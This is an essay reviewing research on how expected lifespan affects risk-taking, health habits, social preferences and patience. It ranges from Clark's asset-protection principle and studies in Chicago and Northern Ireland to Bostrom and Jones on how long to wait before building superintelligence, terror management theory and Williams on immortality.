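The mathematical biologist Colin Clark set out the asset-protection principle in 1994. The asset is the number of offspring an animal can still expect to have. Suppose a mouse leaving its burrow to feed runs a 1% risk that an owl will kill it, and finds enough food to raise 0.05 extra young on average. A mouse that expects ten more young should stay at home, because the risk would lose it 0.1 young on average, but one that expects only two should go out, because it would lose only 0.02.

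Reinhardt (2002), in *Asset protection in juvenile salmon*, takes from Clark the predictions that animals should become more cautious as they build up assets and should generally accept more danger later in the feeding season. Tests of the asset protection principle have had mixed results. *Life stage shapes condition-dependent foraging under predation risk in an electric fish* reports that adult sand knifefish in poor condition took more risks on moonlit nights than adults in good condition, while condition made little difference to juveniles. In *Body mass and sex, but not breeding condition and season*, a study of yellow-necked mice, breeding condition and season had no clear influence on how boldly the mice explored, though both should affect future reproduction.

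The knifefish live short lives and breed mostly in a single season at the end, so a thin adult has to find food soon or lose its only chance to breed. An animal that breeds for many years can skip a season and recover. A longer-lived animal therefore has more to lose and less reason to take risks when things go badly.

A hungry animal that takes risks can also lose its reason to be bold, because if it survives it finds more food and then has as much to protect as its cautious neighbours. *Recent models for adaptive personality differences* describes cases in which the difference in boldness lasts anyway, for instance because each risky trip brings in too little food for the hungry animal to catch up.

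### Dangers that people cannot avoid

Poor people in rich countries smoke more, exercise less and follow medical advice less often, even where health care is free. Nettle (2010), in *Why Are There Social Gradients in Preventative Health Behavior?*, offers a model to explain this. He assumes that poor people face more dangers they can't control, and that looking after one's health takes time and energy away from other useful things, such as earning money or finding a partner. Under these assumptions, the best amount of effort to put into health is lower for poor people.

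Avoiding one danger is worth less to someone whom another danger may kill anyway. Suppose that smoking adds 1 percentage point to each of two men's yearly risk of death, and that their risks never change with age. The first man also faces a 4% yearly risk that he cannot avoid, so giving up smoking cuts his total risk from 5% to 4% and raises his life expectancy from 20 years to 25. The second man's unavoidable risk is only 0.5%, so the same reduction raises his life expectancy from 67 years to 200.

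In *The Uncontrollable Mortality Risk Hypothesis*, Brown and Pepper (2024) restate the idea in terms of what people believe. They propose that people who think they are likely to die from causes beyond their control should be less motivated to look after their health. Brown and Pepper prefer "uncontrollable" to the ambiguous "extrinsic" because their focus is whether a person can do anything about the danger.

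By that standard, ageing is the largest uncontrollable risk. If medicine ended it and left everyone with an American 17-year-old's risk of death, 0.05% a year, most of the remaining deaths would come from accidents, violence and suicide. Someone who halved that risk would add 2,000 years to her life expectancy. A 40-year-old today who cut her yearly risk by the same 0.025 percentage points would gain less than three months. The hypothesis therefore implies, as asset protection does, that people who stopped ageing would have far more reason to be careful.

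In surveys, people who feel they have little control over their risk of death report making less effort to stay healthy. Brown and Pepper also cite a renewal programme in the north-east of England that dealt with damp and draughty housing, among other things. Residents felt safer afterwards, and fewer of them smoked. In Glasgow, people whose homes had been improved were less likely to smoke and more likely to eat fruit and vegetables. Brown and Pepper call this a double dividend, because making people safer would also lead them to take better care of themselves. But a warm, dry home could make it easier to stop smoking without changing how long anyone expects to live.

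### Violent deaths in Chicago

The best-known evidence comes from a 1997 study of 77 Chicago neighbourhoods by the psychologists Margo Wilson and Martin Daly. Men's life expectancy at birth ranged from about 54 to 77 years across the neighbourhoods. Homicide rates ranged from 1.3 to 156 per 100,000 people a year and were lower where life expectancy was higher. The correlation was −0.88, extremely strong for social data. Wilson and Daly excluded homicides from their life expectancy figures because the killings would otherwise have produced part of the correlation. They suggested that young men who see few people reach old age have less reason to avoid a dangerous fight.

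Leaving out homicides did not fully solve the problem. Men who take risks also die in car crashes and from drink and drugs, and those deaths still lowered a neighbourhood's life expectancy. Some of the correlation may therefore exist because recklessness shortens lives, rather than the reverse.

The other difficulty is poverty, because unemployment could cause both early deaths and violence in the same neighbourhoods even if nobody there considered life expectancy. A University of Washington study of Chicago census data and death records from 1970 and 1990 linked homicide, suicide and fatal accidents to joblessness and the strain it puts on families. Wilson and Daly had data only on neighbourhoods, so they could not compare rich and poor men living in the same one.

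### Preventable deaths in Northern Ireland

Uggla and Mace (2015) dealt with both problems much better in *Effects of local extrinsic mortality rate, crime and sex ratio*. For nearly nine years, they followed everyone in Northern Ireland who was aged 16 to 59 at the 2001 census, except residents of institutions such as prisons and care homes. They divided deaths into those that people could have prevented by their own behaviour and those they could not. Counting only the second kind, they calculated a death rate for each of 570 wards of about 2,900 people. They then asked whether people in wards with high rates were more likely to die a preventable death, after allowing for age, education, housing, car ownership, employment and family situation.

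| Men aged 16–44 in 2001 | Increase in the rate of preventable death, highest third of wards against lowest |
|---|---|
| Accidents, suicide and alcohol, by unavoidable mortality | 18% (95% interval 3–34%) |
| Accidents, suicide and alcohol, by crime | 21% (2–43%) |
| Other preventable diseases, by unavoidable mortality | 26% (5–51%) |
| All preventable deaths among poorer men, by unavoidable mortality | 39% (20–63%) |

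Local unavoidable mortality did not help predict preventable deaths among better-off men or among women, rich or poor. The uncontrollable mortality risk hypothesis does not obviously explain why only poor men should respond to this mortality. Uggla and Mace suggest that money may protect richer men from local dangers, but this would not explain the result for poor women.

The effect of place was also much smaller than the effect of poverty. About 118 of every 10,000 poorer men in this age group died a preventable death during the study, compared with 43 of every 10,000 better-off men, before adjustment for age or other differences. Census questions about cars and housing cannot measure everything that makes a man poor, so some of the 39% may still reflect poverty.

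Poor medical care could also have contributed. Uggla and Mace counted a death as beyond a person's control if prompt treatment would have prevented it. A ward with a bad clinic would have more of these deaths, and its smokers might also die sooner of diseases that count as preventable. People also copy each other. Nettle's *Large Differences in Publicly Visible Health Behaviours across Two Neighbourhoods* (2011) notes that people find it harder to stop smoking when others around them smoke, so a habit that began for some other reason could persist in a ward whatever its death rate.

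Neither theory easily explains the effect of age. A man of 20 has far more years to lose than a man of 50, yet accidental deaths in Northern Ireland were high among the young. Young men may take more risks because they have more to gain, such as status or a partner. In earlier work on the same population, Uggla and Mace found more preventable deaths among men without partners or dependent children. If young men do take risks for these gains, a longer life would not necessarily make them cautious, since they would still want partners and status.

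### Fear of COVID-19 and gambling with money

Asset protection concerns actions that endanger life, whereas economists usually use "risk" to mean how widely the possible outcomes vary. A man might refuse to bet €100 on a coin toss and still smoke 20 cigarettes a day.

Boon-Falleur, Dormont and Chevallier (2022) studied risk-taking in the economists' sense in *Does higher perceived risk of morbidity and mortality decrease risk-taking?* In June 2020 they asked 3,353 people in France to estimate their own chances of catching COVID-19, becoming very ill from it and dying of it. The participants also chose between a 50% chance of winning €300 and various guaranteed sums.

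A simple comparison would be misleading, because reckless people might go to crowded places and then rightly think themselves likely to fall ill. Boon-Falleur and colleagues therefore used only the part of people's fear that they could trace to the share of the local population that had died of the disease. Chance largely determined where the virus spread in those first months, so the spread should have been unrelated to how bold the residents were.

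People who felt in more danger chose the safe sum more often. One step up in perceived risk had a surprisingly large estimated effect, about nine times the usual difference between men and women. Places with many deaths may also have lost more jobs and customers, which would give people another reason to be careful with money. The effect on patience was unclear, because people who saw either little danger or a great deal were less patient than those in between.

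These results are compatible with the evidence from Northern Ireland. Boon-Falleur and colleagues suggest that people who expected to fall ill were afraid of medical bills or lost wages and could not afford to lose money as well. Their measure of fear averaged the chances of infection, serious illness and death, so it covered much more than the prospect of a shorter life.

A longer life could lead people to take more risks with their money and fewer with their lives. Someone with 2,000 years left who lost her savings at 60 would have time to earn them back many times over, so she could invest more boldly than she can now. But a fatal crash would take all of those years from her, so she would have more reason to avoid one.

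### What a 1-in-10,000 risk costs

Suppose one long motorcycle trip carries a 1-in-10,000 risk of death. A rider with 40 years left would lose 40/10,000 of a year on average, or about 1.5 days. With 2,000 years left, she would lose 73 days. If she would give up a week of her life for the pleasure of the trip, she should go if she has 40 years left but stay at home if she has 2,000.

Discounting changes this. If her hazard rate is a constant *h* and she discounts future years at a rate *ρ* for reasons other than death, her remaining life is worth

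V = 1/(ρ + h)

years of life today. With 40 years left, *h* is 1/40, or 2.5% a year, and at a discount rate of 3% her remaining life is worth about 18 years. With 2,000 years left, *h* is 0.05% and her life is worth about 33. The extra 1,960 years do not even double its value, because she gives almost no weight to most of them. The trip costs her 16 hours in the first case and 29 in the second, and in both cases she should go. Even if she could never die of anything else, it would cost her only about half an hour more.

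| Discount rate apart from risk of death | Cost of the trip with 40 years left | Cost of the trip with 2,000 years left | Highest risk of death worth taking to go from 40 years to 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.5 days | 73 days | 98% |
| 1% | 1.0 days | 3.5 days | 70% |
| 3% | 0.7 days | 1.2 days | 45% |

Assuming a constant risk of death keeps the arithmetic simple, but real people with 40 years left face little risk now and much more later. If the bookkeeper were certain to live 40 more years, those years would be worth 23 undiscounted years to her at a discount rate of 3%, and the gap between the short life and the long one would be smaller still. Whether people would become much more cautious in long lives therefore depends mainly on how patient they are.

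A longer life is a much weaker reason to avoid a risk when the benefit is a lasting improvement rather than a brief pleasure. An operation that cures constant back pain might carry the same 1-in-10,000 risk as the trip, but it would improve every year the patient has left. With 2,000 years ahead of her, she would have 50 times as much to lose and 50 times as many years free of pain to gain, so her decision should not change.

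Habits matter more than single trips. If the bookkeeper took the same trip every week, she would add 0.52 percentage points to her yearly risk of death. A life expectancy of 40 years would fall to 33, and one of 2,000 would fall to 175. Someone who did not discount the future would think the trips were not nearly worth that loss, but at a discount rate of 3%, they would reduce the present value of the longer life only from 33 years to 28.

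### Gambling for a longer life

The last column of the table reverses the question. Suppose a doctor offers the bookkeeper a treatment that will either kill her at once or raise her life expectancy from 40 years to 2,000. If she cares only about her expected number of years, she should accept any risk of death below *x*, where

(1 − x) × 2,000 = 40

This gives 98%. At a discount rate of 3%, she should accept a risk of up to 45%.

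The calculation assumes that both lives are equally pleasant per year, that the treatment will never become safer, that she does not mind leaving her family behind, and that a life twice as long is twice as good. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) observes that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, so he uses a formula from health economics in which each extra year adds less value. If the value of a life grows with the 0.74th power of its length, in line with the figure he uses, doubling a life makes it about 1.67 times as good. The bookkeeper would then accept a risk of up to 40% to double her lifespan, and would refuse the coin toss. The break-even risks for the 2,000-year treatment would fall from 98% to 94% without discounting, and from 45% to about 35% with it.

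Old people also seem to value the time they have left. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. One might have expected people with so little time left to trade more of it, especially as many of them were ill.

People who discount future years would become much less willing to gamble for more life as lives lengthened. At a discount rate of 3% a year, someone with 40 years left should accept up to a 23% risk of immediate death for the chance to have 80, while someone with 2,000 years left should accept less than a 1% risk for the chance to have 4,000.

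### How fast to build advanced AI

Some economists and philosophers treat developing advanced AI as a gamble of this kind. AI might kill everyone, or it might help medicine end ageing. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how large a risk of extinction a society should accept in return for the benefits.

In Jones's model, faster economic growth alone justifies very little risk. He supposes that AI would raise growth from 2% to 10% a year, and that extra spending quickly loses its value as people get richer. Under two common assumptions about how quickly this happens, society should accept an extinction risk of at most 4.9% or 1.9%. Even infinite wealth would raise these limits only to 7.1% and 2.6%, because money can improve a life only up to a point.

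The limits rise to 29% and 26.5% if AI also halves the death rate from 1% a year to 0.5%, which would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Extra years do not lose their value the way extra money does. In the formula for the bookkeeper's treatment, most of the increase comes from the lower total discount rate. Jones uses a discount rate of 1% apart from death, so halving the death rate cuts the total from 2% to 1.5%. Lives are then worth a third more, which justifies a risk of 25% before counting any gain in wealth.

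Jones assumes that society must choose once and that the risk is fixed. Bostrom adds the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. He writes about superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, and considers only the interests of people alive today. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. If people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 if they survive its launch, launching it at once raises life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 97%.

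That figure applies only if the alternative is never to launch. When people can wait, each year of delay reduces the risk of catastrophe but gives some of them time to die of other causes. Let *m₀* be the yearly risk of death before launch, *m₁* the risk afterwards, and *r* the rate at which safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe. Rearranging Bostrom's solution, people should launch once that risk has fallen to

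P = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

The table applies this formula to groups with different lifespans. It assumes that a launch today would carry a 50% risk of killing everyone, that the risk falls by a tenth each year, and that nobody discounts the future.

| Years left on average without superintelligence | Risk at which to launch | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 54% | None |
| 40 | 19% | 9 years |
| 60 | 13% | 13 years |
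| 200 | 4% | 24 years |
| 1,400 | None | Never launch |

Under these assumptions, the wish to build superintelligence quickly is largely an artifact of mortality. People with eight years left should want it now, while people who could already expect 1,400 years would gain only a better quality of life, which this version of the model leaves out. The table probably understates how long the young should wait, because it spreads their risk of death evenly over their lives, whereas a 20-year-old in a rich country is very likely to survive the next two decades.

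Bostrom makes the same point with an example. If people became confident that medicine would soon slow age-related decline by 90%, they might reasonably put off superintelligence for 50 years, since most of them would still be alive to benefit. Longevity medicine could therefore change how much danger people are willing to accept from superintelligence, if the medicine arrives first.

If the person with 40 years left discounts the future at 3% a year, she should wait 11 years instead of nine, because the centuries she might gain count for less. But if life after superintelligence would also be much more pleasant, discounting can favour an earlier launch, since impatient people want the better life to start soon. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have a finished system to study, so he tends to favour developing the technology quickly, then pausing for months or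 a few years before using it widely.

### Future people, grandchildren and consent

The most obvious objection is that extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might be born later. Suppose that humanity would otherwise last another 10,000 years, with 100 million births a year, for a total of a trillion future people. Each percentage point of extinction risk would then mean ten billion fewer lives on average. About 62 million people now die each year. If all lives count equally, it would be worth waiting 160 years to reduce the risk by a single percentage point, even if superintelligence would have prevented every death in the meantime. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that very long delays can be justified on these grounds.

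Counting future people can also favour taking risks. Jones considers a world in which the same number of people are born every year and nobody discounts the future. If AI doubled everyone's lifespan, including those of all later generations, a planner who added up everyone's welfare would accept a 50% risk of extinction. That conclusion assumes there is no safer way to get the longer lives. If waiting some decades would make them possible at a much lower risk, future people would gain from the delay.

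Some opponents of delay argue that extinction by AI would differ from extinction by an asteroid, because AI systems could carry on their own civilisation. If their lives were worth as much as human lives, the future would not lose its value, and the main question would again be what is best for people alive now. But nobody knows whether such systems would be conscious, or whether they would care about anything that makes a future worth having. Many people also want humanity to continue for its own sake.

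Self-interest may lead individuals to accept more danger than humanity as a whole should. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), an earlier analysis of the same choice, Binder found that it could be rational for humanity to accept risks of a few per cent, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept higher ones. An ageing head of an AI company, for instance, could gain centuries of life from an early launch that would leave most young people worse off.

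Few people are that selfish, though. Bostrom acknowledges that a grandmother might want a slower pace than her own health would suggest, because her grandchildren have more time. He thinks this roughly cancels out, since young people also have parents and grandparents who cannot wait. Häggström (2026) replies in *Full speed ahead!* that concern for others extends to people not yet born, whom Bostrom's calculation leaves out. Häggström also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. If he is right, formulas that add up expected years are a very poor description of what people want. Replying online to readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he considers the interests of existing people only one part of ethics, but one worth studying separately.

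Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the informed agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. Such a vote would still leave out everyone born later, and its result might depend on how long the voters expected to live. If Bostrom's model is roughly right about people's interests, people who had already stopped ageing would have good reason to vote for a much slower pace than they would choose today.

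## Experiments that lengthen the imagined future or bring death to mind

Some psychologists ask volunteers to imagine having more time to live and see whether their choices change. Others remind people of death. Both methods allow random assignment, which is rarely possible in studies of real changes in life expectancy. But they change only what people are thinking about, usually for a few minutes.

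### Old friends and new ones

Older people tend to see fewer people than younger ones, and to spend more of their time with family and close friends. The psychologist Laura Carstensen explains this with socioemotional selectivity theory, which holds that people's social preferences depend on how much time they think they have left. People who expect to have plenty of time have good reason to explore, because new acquaintances and new knowledge may be useful for decades. As they come to expect less time, they have more reason to seek what is meaningful now, which often means being with people they already love. If the theory is right, expecting more time would reverse older people's preference for family and close friends.

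Suppose a woman of 78 expects to live another ten years and could spend her free Saturdays with either her sister or a new neighbour. The neighbour would take two years to become a close friend, leaving eight years of friendship. If the woman had 2,000 years left, the same two years would give her up to 1,998 years of friendship. If her sister had also stopped ageing, she could spend her Saturdays with her sister after those two years.

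Researchers usually test the theory with one question, which asks participants whether they would spend a free half hour with a close relative, a recent acquaintance who seems to have much in common with them, or the author of a book they have read. Jiang and Carstensen (2023) also used this question in *COVID-19 reduced age differences in social motivation*. In most past studies, 50% to 75% of participants chose the relative.

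Fung, Carstensen and Lutz (1999), in *Influence of time on social preferences*, compared older and younger people in the United States and Hong Kong. In both places, only the older people preferred familiar companions. That preference disappeared when the researchers asked them to imagine that a medical advance had lengthened their lives. When participants imagined that their time was limited, both young and old preferred familiar companions.

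Hong Kong's handover from Britain to China in 1997 also provided a natural test, because many residents saw it as the end of an era. A year before the handover, only older people preferred familiar companions. Two months before it, Fung and colleagues found the same preference among younger people, but a year afterwards, once again only older people showed it.

The handover did not shorten anyone's life, and neither does the move to a distant place that participants often imagine in these experiments. People therefore seem to turn to those they love when any part of their life is about to end. A woman with 2,000 years left would still leave jobs and cities, and she might want to see her closest friends before each departure.

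Fung and Carstensen found a similar pattern in a 2003 study of advertisements, which the Association for Psychological Science describes in *Reminders of Years Left, Not Lived, Motivate Older People*. Older adults were more likely than younger ones to prefer slogans about treasured moments over slogans about discovery. The difference disappeared when the older adults first imagined living 20 years longer than they expected.

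These results are good evidence that the preference for familiar companions depends partly on beliefs, since ageing bodies and decades of habit cannot change in a few minutes. They are weaker evidence that values change, because a grandfather who would rather meet an author this afternoon now that he has 20 more years to see his family does not love his family any less.

### SARS, September 11 and COVID-19

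Frightening events seem to have the same effect on young people as imagining that time is short. Earlier research found that young people's choices resembled those of older people during the 2003 SARS epidemic in Hong Kong and shortly after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Jiang and Carstensen looked for the same pattern in the United States during the COVID-19 pandemic, with two surveys at its first peak and two after vaccines arrived, each with different people. The table gives the share who chose the relative.

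| Survey | Aged 18–35 | Aged 36–59 | Aged 60 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 (254 people) | 66% | 71% | 77% |
| May 2020 (577 people) | 65% | 67% | 72% |
| March 2021 (527 people) | 58% | 71% | 73% |
| June 2021 (490 people) | 51% | 63% | 71% |

Jiang and Carstensen's conclusion that young adults had become indistinguishable from older ones in 2020 is too strong. They found no significant difference between the age groups in either survey that year, but combining the two surveys from each year gives a gap between the youngest and oldest groups of about 8 percentage points in 2020, at the peak of the pandemic, and 18 in 2021. Most of the difference between the two years came from young adults, as the theory predicts. About 65% of them chose the relative in 2020 and 54% in 2021, while the figure for the oldest group hardly changed.

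Fear of death is only one possible reason. The relative in the question was someone the participant had not seen recently, and in the spring of 2020 many people had gone weeks without seeing their parents and may simply have missed them. The researchers also recruited people from different websites for different surveys, so the young adults of 2021 may have differed from those of 2020 in other ways. In June 2021, 49% of fully vaccinated young adults chose the relative, compared with 57% of other young adults. But only 58 young adults were not fully vaccinated, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

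COVID-19 was also much less dangerous to the young than to the old, and a healthy 25-year-old's life expectancy barely changed. Serious illness is a better test because it often shortens life. A presentation published by the National Academies lists personal illness among the events that make young people's preferences resemble those of the old. But illness can also leave people tired and in need of care, and either could make them prefer their families to strangers.

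### Measuring how much time people think they have

If beliefs about time left explain the effects of age, people who see less time ahead should show those effects more strongly. Psychologists usually measure these beliefs with the Future Time Perspective scale, a questionnaire that Carstensen and Frieder Lang developed in the 1990s. Chu and Carstensen (2022), in *Revisiting the Role of Perceived Time Horizons in Socioemotional Selectivity Theory*, acknowledge that several studies found no link between seeing a limited future and either greater emotional well-being or older people's tendency to attend more to good news than to bad. In some studies, people who saw a limited future felt worse.

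The scale may be partly responsible. It measures perceived opportunities as well as time, so a depressed 30-year-old who sees no opportunities can score as though she had few years left. Wording can also change how long the future seems. *Temporal Frames of Life Expectancy* (Tetik, 2022) reports that people think of their remaining life as shorter when told they can expect to live another 34 years than when told the age they can expect to reach.

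*Future Time Perspective in Occupational Teams* found no overall relation between workers' age and their preference for a familiar team over a new one. Among people who saw the same amount of working life ahead of them, the older ones were more likely to prefer the new team. Perhaps experience makes people more confident with strangers, which would offset the effect of having less time. If so, people who lived for centuries might become more open to new companions, because they would have both more time and more experience.

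Adjusting to a shorter or longer future may also take mental effort. *Time perspective and social preference in older and younger adults* (2016) describes two experiments, one with 101 younger adults and one with 42 younger and 39 older adults. Participants' choices between close companions and knowledgeable ones normally shifted with how much time they imagined having, but not when they were mentally tired. The samples are small, but if the result is right, people were working out what to do with the time available, and a tired person with centuries ahead might keep choosing companions the way she always had.

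### Minutes and money

Age has almost no relation to how steeply people discount future money, although older people are much more likely to die before a payment arrives. One explanation is that money is the wrong reward to study, because people can leave money to their children but can't leave them an enjoyable experience.

Shavit, Anderson and Carstensen (2023), in *Older Age Is Associated With Temporal Discounting of Time Use*, had 120 people aged 22 to 96 do boring tasks in a laboratory. Participants could replace five minutes of boredom that day with an emotionally meaningful version of the task, or replace more minutes at their next visit, six months later. They then made similar choices about money. Older participants were less willing than younger ones to wait for the meaningful minutes, but no less willing to wait for money.

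The risk of dying is too small to account for this. An American man of 80 has about a 2.6% chance of dying within six months. That would reduce the expected value of ten minutes at the next visit to 9.7 minutes, so he should still prefer waiting to getting five minutes today. He might reasonably worry more about being too ill to come back.

Shavit and colleagues propose that older people value time more because they have less of it. This could explain why they would give up money for a better afternoon, but it doesn't fully explain why they want it now. In six months they will have even less time left, so their time should be at least as valuable then. Their preference for having it now fits better with the other half of Carstensen's theory, that people with little time left pay more attention to the present. People who stopped ageing might then become more willing to put off enjoyable experiences,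 even if their choices about money stayed the same.

### A frightening news story

Life-history theory led some psychologists to expect that signs of danger would make people impatient and reckless. *The Influence of Mortality and Socioeconomic Status on Risk and Delayed Rewards* (Griskevicius, Tybur and colleagues, 2011) tested this with an invented newspaper article, "Dangerous Times Ahead", about rising violence and death in the United States. In the first experiment, a comparison group of students read an article of similar length about a person looking for lost keys. In the later two, the comparison group read nothing.

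The students then made choices about money, such as between a 50% chance of $800 and a guaranteed sum that ranged from $100 to $700, or between $100 tomorrow and $110 to $170 in 90 days. They also answered questions about how wealthy their families had been.

Students who had grown up relatively poor took more risks after reading the article and tended to prefer getting money sooner, while those from wealthier homes became more patient and, in the second experiment, clearly more cautious. Students' childhood wealth mattered more than their present wealth. In *Environmental contingency in life history strategies* (2011), a companion set of experiments, signs of danger made people from poorer homes want children sooner, even at the expense of their education or careers, while people from wealthier homes wanted to wait.

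If these results held up, they would suggest that a dangerous or deprived childhood shapes how people later respond to the threat of death. Longer lives would then affect people differently depending on how they grew up. But the samples were small, and some of the statistical tests were lenient. The effect on patience in the second experiment was significant only under a one-sided test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction. Under a two-sided test, chance alone would produce a result at least this large about 8% of the time.

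Pepper, Corby and colleagues (2017) repeated the second experiment three times in Britain for *The influence of mortality and socioeconomic status on risk and delayed rewards*, changing the shootings in the article to stabbings.

| Experiment | Participants | Did childhood wealth change the effect on risk-taking? | Did it change the effect on patience? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, first | 97 students | Yes | Not measured |
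| United States, second | 71 students | Yes | Yes, but weakly |
| United States, third | 44 students | Not measured | Yes |
| Britain, first | 72 students | No | No |
| Britain, second | 159 people online | No | No |
| Britain, third | 162 people online | No | No |

Combining the three British experiments did not reveal the effect either. The British article made readers feel less uncertain about the world than the original had, which might have weakened the effect. To check, Pepper and colleagues asked readers in the third experiment how dangerous the article had made the world seem. Those who found the world less safe took fewer risks, whatever their childhood had been like. The only recurring pattern, which nobody had predicted, was that men became more patient after reading the article and women less so. Until someone repeats that result, it is best treated as a coincidence.

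### Terror management theory

In terror management theory, people want to stay alive but know that they will die, which could cause paralysing anxiety. According to the theory, they control this anxiety in two main ways. They defend their worldview, the shared beliefs that make life seem orderly and meaningful. They also live up to their culture's standards, which gives them self-esteem and the hope of surviving death, either literally in an afterlife or symbolically through what they leave behind.

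If the theory is right, patriotism, religious conviction, ambition and the wish for a legacy could all be partly artifacts of mortality. Kelley and Schmeichel (2015), in *Thinking about Death Reduces Delay Discounting*, list having children and creative work among the ways people seek symbolic immortality. A teacher, for instance, might feel that part of her will live on in her students. The paper also cites research in which people with a stronger sense of symbolic immortality reported less anxiety about death and reacted less defensively to reminders of it.

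In a typical experiment, some participants write about what will happen to them when they die, and others write about something unpleasant but not fatal, such as dental pain. The researchers then measure, for example, how harshly each group would punish someone who broke a moral rule. Early studies found large effects. Kelley and Schmeichel cite a meta-analysis in which the average correlation between being reminded of death and the response was 0.35. With an effect that large, about 77% of people who had thought about death would score above the other group's average.

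The average experiment had only about 87 participants, though, so selective publication could have inflated that figure. If the true correlation were 0.1, about 15% of experiments of that size would reach the usual threshold for significance, and those that did so in the predicted direction would show a correlation of at least 0.21. If journals published mainly those experiments, the average published effect would be more than twice the true one.

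Many Labs 4, a replication project published in 2022, tested the theory by repeating a 1994 experiment. In the original, American students who had written about death showed a stronger preference for the writer of a pro-American essay over the writer of an essay critical of the country. Twenty-one laboratories tested 2,220 people, and some followed advice from the original researchers. The project did not reproduce the effect with or without that advice.

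Armand Chatard, Gilad Hirschberger and Tom Pyszczynski (one of the theory's founders) objected that the project had departed from its own plan by keeping laboratories with too few participants. When they excluded those laboratories, they found the effect among those that had followed the original researchers' advice. Julia Haaf and colleagues then analysed the data under many different rules for excluding participants and laboratories, and most of the results counted against the effect. The failed replication is a good reason to distrust the average effect of 0.35, though it cannot by itself refute hundreds of experiments with different designs.

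Experiments on patience have also produced conflicting results. Kelley and Schmeichel asked 118 students to write about either their own death or dental pain, then to choose between $50 now and a larger sum in three months. On average, those who had written about death would wait for $66.67, while the others wanted $72.84. Thinking about death seemed to make people more patient, the opposite of what Griskevicius and colleagues had found among students from poorer homes. Kelley and Schmeichel suggested that thinking about one's own death might differ from reading about danger in general.

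The apparent conflict may not be real. *Thinking about neither death nor poverty affects delay discounting* (Tunney and Raybould, 2022) repeated the experiment online with 189 people and found no significant difference. The difference it observed was in the opposite direction from the original. It also found an error in the original calculation of discount rates, but the original result remained significant after correction.

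Kelley and Schmeichel could use the theory to predict either that thinking about death would make people more patient, because they would want to build something lasting, or that it would make them less patient, because suppressing the thought would leave them with less self-control.

### Legacy without ageing

Awareness of death could be one reason people want a legacy even if reminders of death have no effect in a laboratory. Everyone in the comparison group also knows that they will die, and has known it since childhood, so a few minutes of writing about death may add very little. The experiments test whether thinking about death at a particular moment changes what people say next, which is a much narrower question than whether they would write novels or found charities if they had never heard of death.

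Terror management theory also does not clearly predict that people would care less about their legacy if they lived longer. It attributes death anxiety to knowing that death will come, and someone who could expect to live another 2,000 years would still know that. She might be less anxious because death seemed far away, or more anxious because an accident could take so many years from her.

### Imagining life at 501

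All these experiments rely on people's ability to picture a future unlike their own. Tausen, Csordas and Macrae (2020), in *The Mental Landscape of Imagining Life Beyond the Current Life Span*, tested that ability directly by asking people to imagine a Monday at work at their present age or at 120, 150, 201 or 501, in perfect health. Participants pictured the distant Mondays as vividly as the present one. But when they rated from 0 to 100 how much the imagined person felt like themselves, the average was 82 at their present age, 74 at 120, 72 at 150, 67 at 201 and 70 at 501.

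The extra 300 years between ages 201 and 501 made no significant difference. Participants may have thought of both ages as the same vague distant future. If so, people asked to plan for another 2,000 years might give much the same answers as people asked to plan for 200, even where the calculations for saving or training are very different.

People who feel little connection to their future selves also tend to save less for them, so many might respond less to news of a much longer life than they would if they could identify with the person they would become. But at a Berlin conference on reversing ageing, 38 supporters of life extension imagined being 180 and felt about as connected to that person as other people felt to their present selves. They also thought such long lives were far more likely than other people did, so others might feel more connected if the medicine existed. Or perhaps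 the conference attracted people who already felt connected to their distant future selves.

Tausen and colleagues also asked how long people would like to live if they did not grow physically older. Among those who gave a number, the median was 137.5 years for online workers and 100 for American students, an age some people already reach. Of the life-extension supporters, 58% wanted to live forever. Some students said their answer would depend on whether the people they loved were still alive.

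Someone who learned that she had stopped ageing would be in much the same position as these participants, with her old habits, the same family and a new idea of the future. The experiments may therefore be a fair guide to what she would want in the first few weeks, but they are a poor guide to what she would want at 300. The older people who became more interested in strangers after imagining 20 more years had not actually spent those years meeting new people. After two centuries of doing so, she might still find new people exciting, or she might prefer to spend a free half-hour with her sister.

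## Whether urgency, courage and meaning need death

Nobody knows whether the bookkeeper would still enjoy meeting strangers at 300. Some philosophers doubt that she would want anything if she lived long enough. Others argue that courage, urgency and even valuing itself make sense only for someone who can die. If they are right, these values are constitutive mortality artifacts.

### Three kinds of long life

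People who debate these arguments often misunderstand each other because they have different kinds of life in mind, as noted in an essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. They may mean living for 1,000 years and then dying of old age, not ageing but still being able to die in an accident, or being unable to die even if one wants to.

The woman who stopped ageing would still die eventually if her hazard rate stayed constant. She would have a chance of living forever only if the rate kept falling. If it started at 0.05% a year and halved every 1,000 years, her total hazard over all future time would be about 0.72, and she would have a 49% chance (e^(−0.72)) of never dying.

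Most supporters of life extension hope for a life without ageing rather than a life that cannot end. The latter is a religious idea, found in accounts of heaven and hell, since no medicine could make a human body indestructible.

### Williams on running out of desires

In *The Makropulos Case* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams argued that anyone who lived long enough would run out of reasons to go on living. The title refers to Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek, who takes an elixir that keeps her at 42 for 300 years. By then everything bores her, so she stops taking it and dies. Williams's argument has four steps:

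1. A person has reason to go on living only if she has categorical desires, which do not depend on her being alive anyway.
2. She remains the same person only if her character stays much the same.
3. Someone with a fixed character can find only a limited range of activities worthwhile.
4. In a long enough life she would do all of them, and repeating them would bore her until she had no categorical desires left.

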